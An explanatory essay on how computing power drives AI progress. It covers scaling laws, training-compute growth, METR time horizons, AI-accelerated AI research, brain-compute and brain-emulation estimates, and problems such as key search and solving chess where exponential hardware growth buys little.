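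Weather forecasting shows how much computing AI models can save. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, while conventional forecasts need a supercomputer. But GraphCast was trained on about 40 years of past weather, which the European weather centre ECMWF had reconstructed by combining observations with its physics-based model. Each new forecast also starts from an estimate of current conditions that forecasters produce in much the same way.

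Protein structure prediction depends much less on simulation. AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that biologists had measured in the laboratory, and its second version scored about 92 out of 100 in the 2020 CASP contest. It can save researchers months of laboratory work or a very long folding simulation. But it doesn't calculate how a protein folds or moves over time, so researchers still simulate those processes.

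Aircraft designers have no comparable archive of measurements and have to create most of their examples by simulation. Generating the data for *HiLiftAeroML* took 836,153 GPU-hours, 16 times as much as the reported training of the learned models. Once trained, the models can estimate further cases with little computing. Engineers who need only a few more cases would save little computing time, and a very different aircraft would probably need new simulations.

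Learned models face a harder problem in climate science because nobody has observed a much warmer world. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend using AI to replace only the uncertain parts of the parameterisations in a physics-based model, which still conserves energy and water. The AI can learn those parts from observations and from detailed simulations of small regions. To supply such training data, Chammas and colleagues simulated clouds over an area of 35 by 54 km ten times faster than real time. The Earth's surface is about 270,000 times as large, so simulating the whole planet in that detail is still far from feasible.

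*Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) uses a learned model to simulate the global atmosphere at storm-resolving scale. Physics-based models at this scale take too much computing power to run many times. One of them, SCREAM, needed 8,192 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer to simulate about 420 days of weather per day of running time, at a grid spacing of 3.3 km. A learned model could make hundreds of runs practical, but if it learns from physics-based simulations, someone still has to run them, and each halving of their grid spacing still takes 8 to 16 times as much computation.

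## What more computing power does for AI

Training a machine-learning model takes a great deal of computing power. For language models, researchers have measured fairly precisely how much more computing power reduces the error in predicting text. Its effect on how well the models do useful work is harder to measure, and forecasters disagree about how much AI progress would slow if growth in computing power slowed.

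### Prediction error and training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2, that probability is typically e⁻², or about 14%.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

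**loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28**

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms shrink as models get larger and train on more text. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer divides a budget of C operations between model size and text in the best way, the formula becomes

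**loss = 1.69 + k/C^0.15**

where k is a constant. The exponent comes from 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28). A tenfold increase in training compute therefore removes about 30% of the error above 1.69, however much compute the developer starts with. Halving that error takes about 90 times as much compute. With constant chip prices, a developer who had spent $1 million on a model would need $90 million to halve the error and about $8 billion to halve it again.

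By this formula, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises the typical probability of the right token only from 14.8% to 16.5%. But a small improvement can matter a lot in a long task. If one mistake anywhere ruins the result, raising the share of steps a model gets right from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps it has an even chance of completing, from 69 to 138.

Scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, follow a different curve from the loss. Earlier studies cited in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that scores rise along a logistic, or S-shaped, curve as training compute grows, so the same increase in compute can change a score greatly in the middle of the range and hardly at all near the top. Loss on ordinary text also does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the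 training process rewards success.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, the 90-fold increase needed to halve the reducible error takes 2.8 years. Once budgets stop growing, better chips alone might increase training compute by roughly 1.5-fold a year, and the same 90-fold increase would then take 11 years.

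Grok 4, released in July 2025 by what is now SpaceX's AI division, had the largest known training run. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. If the largest run grew fivefold each year from then, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. No run that large is known, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute.

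### Better algorithms and cheaper use

Developers also get more out of each operation. Researchers describe the combined effect as

**effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Algorithmic efficiency triples when a new training method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses as a baseline a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a rate of 3.5-fold a year from the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. The 95% range for that rate runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so its closeness to the 2024 estimate is weaker confirmation than it appears.

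Effective compute grows about 15-fold a year when algorithms improve threefold and training compute grows fivefold. Better chips contribute a factor of only about 1.5 to the growth in training compute, if developers get the recent average improvement in price-performance. Larger budgets and longer training runs contribute the remaining factor of about 3.3.

The price of using a model has fallen too. Gundlach and colleagues combined historical prices with test results from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to the cost of running them because any company can run them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found that better algorithms cut the cost about threefold a year.

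Epoch AI reports a far wider range of price declines, from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower partly because they count the cost of a whole test instead of the price per token, and recent models write many more tokens before they answer. Their data also leave out the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Even within their data, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on one science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

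Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Developers have made these models larger and let them reason for longer, which more than cancels the savings. About half of the progress on the science test was associated with higher spending per question. The share was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

### Uses that need a great deal of computing

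Cheaper inference helps most with uses that need a lot of it. Memory, arithmetic speed and price each limit some of these uses more than others.

Memory is probably the tightest technical limit on large teams of AI agents. Agents on the same chip can share a model's weights, but each needs its own record of what it has read and written. For Llama-3.1-8B, this record takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens needs 13 gigabytes, almost as much as the model's 16 gigabytes of weights. A B300 chip has room for the weights and about 20 such agents, however fast its arithmetic is. Developers can compress the records to fit more agents on each chip, but the shortage of high-bandwidth memory still limits how many chips producers can make.

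Long reasoning is limited mainly by price and memory speed. A model writes its reasoning one token after another, so at 50 tokens per second a million tokens take five and a half hours. Faster memory would shorten that wait, while extra chips would mostly allow more attempts in parallel. A user may find the reasoning too expensive well before it reaches a million tokens. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3-high, an early reasoning model, on a set of puzzles.

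Generating video depends more on arithmetic speed. Many video generators work on a whole clip at once and refine it in repeated passes, so they do more calculation for each number they fetch from memory. If every part of a clip has to be compared with every other part, a clip twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. Faster chips would help directly. Until they arrive, the cost of the arithmetic limits how much video people generate.

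A robot that has to react quickly may need to run its model on its own small chip. In *Exstill*'s example, the part of the work that depends on the model's size takes 2.8 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B on a data-center chip. With a twentieth of the memory bandwidth, it would take 56 milliseconds, so the robot could run the model at most 18 times a second. A data center can read the weights once for many users at a time, which a single robot can't do. Memory bandwidth and battery power are therefore likely to limit robots before the world's supply of chips does. More data centers could still help by training better models for robots.

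### The length of tasks that AI can do

Tests of whole tasks give a better idea of useful ability than prediction error does. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR calls this length the 50% time horizon.

To find an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the tasks six times and fits a logistic curve to show how its success rate changes as tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster.

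An agent with a two-hour horizon can be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and reached roughly an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, and the older trend implied somewhat less than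 20 hours by the end of the year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

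Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length added a roughly equal amount of difficulty, so recent doublings are easier to compare with each other than with early ones.

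Everyday work is much harder for AI than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine at Google. The gap is smaller when the same models are compared, but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, which a constant share of impossible tasks would not easily explain.

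### What slower growth in computing would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in computing would delay longer time horizons. They start from two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computing power E for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much the extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When E grows steadily, A ends up growing at λ/β times the same rate. If F is a power law and training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

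**growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power**

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of the time horizon, because it slows both training and algorithmic progress.

They checked part of this model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Their estimate implies that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The trend showed signs of flattening at the highest levels of compute, and two families are a small sample.

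Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach a one-month horizon seven years late. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

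Nobody can test those delays directly, because the slowdown in this scenario has not happened yet. But the claim that horizons grow in proportion to computing power can be tested against the 2026 data, and it fits them poorly. A doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year, and a doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold. For the rule to hold, computing power would also have had to start doubling about twice as often. OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Even if chips give 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year, total computing power would grow only 4.5-fold to sixfold a year.

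The 2033 date now looks much too late. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2028, before a slowdown starting that year could delay them much. The slowdown could still delay higher reliability and longer tasks.

The faster growth might come from a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, attributes the speedup partly to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand very quickly because it had used little of their computing power. The essay predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of that power. The November figures show no slowdown. If this explanation is right, horizons will again grow roughly in step with total computing power.

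### Whether better algorithms need more computing

The model's most contestable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on computing power and not on researchers. Barnett estimated how much computing went into the original experiments behind 36 improvements in training methods used for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the experiments that needed more than a negligible amount, the number of operations rose 2.5-fold a year. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2017 on a single machine with eight GPUs.

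Researchers may have needed less computing power than their rising use suggests. Barnett also calculated that about half of the improvements would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the total operations used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no operations for their experiments because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though some required many chips to test.

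These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models and everything that companies keep secret. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers need large experiments to know which ideas to adopt. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical improvement will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, a small fraction of the chips a leading developer owns. If computing power grew more slowly, developers could probably still come up with many new ideas, but they could test fewer of them at full scale.

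### AI that speeds up AI research

AI progress could also continue through a slowdown in computing if AI did much more of the research. The best evidence that this has begun comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly the company's models were improving on an index that combines many benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3-fold to threefold, and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

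METR's researchers thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, but they had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check this conclusion because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's computing power was also growing quickly throughout, so its experience does not show what AI could do for research while computing power stood still.

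Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much research labor AI would have to add to double the pace of AI progress. Training compute also drives progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and research labor matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so this speedup would take four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate is that doubling the pace today would take ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12-fold.

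Whitfill and colleagues' appendix includes a version of their model with research labor, which can be used to estimate how much of that labor AI would have to contribute in a slowdown. If computing power grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, their figures for OpenAI imply that research labor would have to grow about eightfold a year to keep time horizons growing at the same rate. The company's staff has grown 1.6-fold. A tenfold gain like the one Cotra estimates would cover slightly more than one year of the required growth, and AI would have to provide a similar gain every year after.

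Both calculations assume that extra labor can always make up for missing experiments. If some questions can be answered only by training a large model, even a very large number of AI researchers would have to wait for chips. They could choose experiments better and waste fewer runs, but those savings have a limit.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when such a process would sustain itself. The condition is that the ratio

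**R = χa/σ**

is greater than 1. Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of further research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development. Below 1, the effect fades.

Computing power is not part of the ratio, so in the basic model more of it speeds up progress without making progress self-sustaining. Likewise, slower growth in computing would not by itself end a self-sustaining process. But Burtsev notes that limited capacity for experiments can lower χ. A shortage of computing could still push the ratio below 1, especially if AI produced ideas much faster than developers could test them. As in Ord's analysis, the time each round of development takes also limits the pace.

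Statements from Google DeepMind support both views. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

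AI may have made Google DeepMind's staff more productive without yet raising the growth rate of its capability index, which would make the two statements easier to reconcile. They still differ on how much of the recent improvement came from computing power. A clear test would need a developer whose computing power stopped growing while AI continued to do much of its research, but the leading developers are all still adding computing power.

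## Brain simulation, and problems that faster computers will not solve

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast AI by asking when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. Cotra's draft report on AI timelines also drew on an estimate from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the brain's computing power, whose results differ by many orders of magnitude.

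### Matching what a brain does

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s a computer with the right software would need to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. The computer would not have to work like a brain. For example, a person multiplying two long numbers mentally uses a great many nerve signals, while a computer does it in one operation.

The "mechanistic" method counts those signals. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to each other across 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. In the whole brain, spikes cross synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times per second. At one FLOP per crossing, the brain's work would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per crossing, to cover learning and the more complicated behaviour of neurons, raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

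The "functional" method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec used the retina, which has about a million output cells. If each cell detects an edge or a movement ten times a second, and each detection takes 100 calculations, the retina does 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But neural networks that predict the signals of retinal cells need far more computing, and scaling their requirements up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

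The "limit" method uses Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase a bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts at body temperature, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases eight bits, that allows about 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is not a strict ceiling, because the brain could in principle compute without erasing bits. Carlsmith found it more persuasive that the brain is far from that efficient, since a single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times kT.

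The "communication" method compares how fast brains and computers move data. By one rough estimate, Nvidia's V100 GPU moves data faster than the brain does, so the brain may compute no faster than the V100, which runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A comparison with supercomputers gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these figures closely and gave them little weight.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and put the chance at less than 10% that it takes more than 10²¹. One H100 exceeds the lower figure in 8-bit arithmetic. A data center with a million of them would reach 2 × 10²¹, so the largest sites of 2026 could reach even the higher figure. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 could match about 40 million brains if each takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only 40 if each takes 10²¹.

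Counting a machine's parts can greatly overestimate how much it computes. Carlsmith applied the mechanistic method to the V100, a chip whose 20 billion transistors can switch about a billion times a second. Counting one FLOP per switch gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's real speed. The method could also underestimate the brain's computation if neurons do more than the simple models include.

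Having enough FLOP/s to run a system also does not mean having enough to create it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier whose training took a billion times as much computation as classifying one picture.

### Copying a particular brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) considered the more demanding goal of scanning one person's brain and building a software model that behaves as that brain would. The computing power required depends on how much detail the model needs. Someone who emulates an old computer can track its bits and ignore the currents in its transistors. Brain emulation likewise requires a scale below which details can be averaged away, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not know where that scale lies.

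They estimated the computing power for each level of detail as

**FLOP/s = number of parts × operations per part per step × steps per second**

A model of the electrical state of every neuron, for example, divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments. Each compartment requires 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10²² FLOP/s. The table also gives the power each level would need on H100s and on chips at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and excluding cooling.

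| What the model tracks | FLOP/s in real time | Power on H100s | Power at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.7 kW | 3.5 W |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 0.7 MW | 3.5 kW |
| Electrical state of each compartment | 10²² | 7 GW | 35 MW |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 7,000 GW | 35 GW |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 70,000 GW | 350 GW |
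| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 700,000 GW | 3,500 GW |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 7 × 10⁸ GW | 3.5 × 10⁶ GW |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 7 × 10²¹ GW | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ GW |

The arithmetic for the first two levels is already affordable. About 200 B300 chips, costing $9 million, reach the second level's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying Sandberg and Bostrom's own inputs for that level gives 10¹⁹, which would raise the price tenfold. They forecast that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, or in 2042 at the slower pace of ordinary computers. If price-performance improves 30% a year, $1 million will buy that much around 2035.

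Memory costs more than arithmetic at this level. The model needs about 8,000 terabytes, half to record which neurons connect to which and half to track the state of each connection. Holding that in the chips' own fast memory would take 28,000 B300s, costing $1.2 billion. Cheaper memory would slow the simulation. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on just 27 processors, but he had to regenerate the connections at every step because he had nowhere to store them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, and the connections did not come from a real brain.

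The electrical model would need about $86 billion worth of B300s. If price-performance doubled every two years, the hardware price would fall to $1 billion around 2039. Ordinary chips could probably never run the model for $1 million, because even at the CMOS limit, five years of electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars.

Simulating a brain in increasing chemical detail soon requires more computing than known chip technology can supply. Even at the CMOS limit, tracking small molecules in one brain would take slightly more power than New York State's peak demand. Tracking the states of protein complexes would take about as much as the world's electricity supply, and tracking individual molecules would take almost 100 times the output of the Sun. Running a simulation 1,000 times slower than real time would cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000, but one simulated day would then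 take almost three years.

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most experts thought that emulating a brain would require a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and small molecules, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in computing power. Better models could reduce the computation needed. A standard model of the currents in a neuron takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simplified one by Izhikevich produces similar firing patterns with 13. Neuroscientists would still have to determine whether the simplified model leaves out something that matters to a working brain, and faster chips would help only by speeding up the tests.

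### Scans and knowledge of neurons

An emulation also needs data about the brain it copies. The workshop agreed on scans that resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete set of these images for a human brain would take up about 10²¹ bytes, 100,000 times the memory needed to run the electrical model. Software then has to trace every fibre through the images and work out how strongly each synapse acts.

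A wiring map alone does not reveal how the neurons behave. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power was clearly not the obstacle for such a small network. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* therefore lists recording the activity of brains as a core requirement, alongside reconstructing their wiring and modelling them.

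*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies experimental data as the main bottleneck to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole insect brains, but they have not recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. The report considers it plausible that animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, could be faithfully emulated within about a decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many.

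Correcting a map of a brain's neurons would cost far more than imaging the brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, for mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At the same rate, correcting the map of a human brain would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

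More computing power could cut that bill by running better tracing software. It can't replace the missing recordings, and few people are working to get them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. If spikes are enough detail, that is later than hardware trends alone would suggest.

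### How many digital minds future hardware could run

AI systems might count as minds without copying any brain. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, defines digital minds by five visible traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, learning, and general intelligence. A system needs several of them but not all. The definition leaves open whether such a system experiences anything. Shiller estimates how many could run at once as

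**number of minds = world FLOP/s × share used for minds / FLOP/s per mind**

In the "moderate" scenario, chip production grows tenfold by 2032, price-performance doubles four times in 13 years, and both then stop growing. The world's AI computing power levels off at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s by 2050. If 0.01% of that power runs digital minds, there could be 44 million digital minds in 2030 and 2.2 billion in 2045. A more optimistic scenario, with a share of 0.1%, gives 280 billion in 2050.

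Those totals imply only 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per mind. Shiller's benchmark is Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023 that would generate about 100 tokens per second at this speed. A model that small would hardly meet the definition. If each mind needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, the moderate estimate for 2045 would fall from 2.2 billion minds to about three million.

The other inputs are just as uncertain. Shiller's scenarios for total computing power in 2050 range from 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP/s, and the share used for minds could be from 0.001% to 10%. The lowest scenario already looks too low, because the combined computing power of AI chips will pass 10²³ FLOP/s around the end of 2026 if this year's sales are 2.5 times last year's.

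Shiller also estimated demand by adding up possible uses, such as virtual friends, assistants and game characters. The median total is 1.3 billion minds in 2050, so Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit. This conclusion depends heavily on each mind needing little computing power. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running 1.3 billion at once would take about 4% of the computing power in the moderate scenario, 400 times the assumed share. Most would not run all the time, though, and Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week.

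### Where exponential growth buys little

For some problems, even decades of exponential growth in computing power make little difference. An encryption key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. If computing power doubles every two years, the longest key that can be broken this way grows by one bit every two years.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. A 128-bit key has 72 more bits, each of which doubles the number of possible keys. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a machine built for the same amount could find a 128-bit key equally fast in 2142. Spending a thousand times as much would bring that date forward by only 20 years.

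All the world's AI chips together could not search every 128-bit key in a practical time. If testing a key takes 1,000 operations, the stock at the end of 2025 could test about 2⁹⁰ keys in a year and would need 270 billion years to test all 2¹²⁸. Finishing in one year would require 38 more doublings of computing power, which would take until about 2100 at one doubling every two years. Growth could continue that long only if a new technology replaced CMOS. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency limit of CMOS, the search would use as much electricity as the world now generates in 670,000 years.

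Solving chess completely, by working out the best result from each of the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, is harder still. At 1,000 operations per position, computing power would have to double every two years for about 117 years before the world's AI chips could process them all in one year. Storing the answers at one bit per position and one bit per atom would take memory weighing about a thirtieth as much as the oceans.

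In general, if the cost of a problem grows as bⁿ, where n is its size, then F times as much computing power raises the largest solvable size by

**log F / log b**

Faster computers add to the largest size of these problems that can be solved, whereas they multiply it for problems whose running time grows as a power of n. For problems that computers can now solve at size 100, the table shows the size they could solve after 20 years of computing power doubling every two years.

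| Cost grows as | Example | Solvable size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| n | Reading through a list | 102,400 |
| n⁴ | Weather simulation with n cells along each side | 566 |
| n⁷ | Coupled cluster calculation for a molecule | 269 |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every key | 110 |

A better algorithm can reduce the amount of computation a problem requires. In 2007 researchers proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but they had to examine only around 10¹⁴, because they could prove the result from the starting position without checking most of the others. A similar proof for chess would require examining far fewer than all 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions, though it would not give the best move in every one.

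Encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers needs much longer keys than a cipher with no known shortcut, because factoring algorithms do not have to try every possibility. An ordinary computer can break a 128-bit factoring-based key almost at once, and in 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number. A large quantum computer would make factoring easier still. It would also cut the search for a 128-bit key to a cipher with no known shortcut to about 2⁶⁴ steps, but users could restore the original level of security by switching to 256-bit keys.
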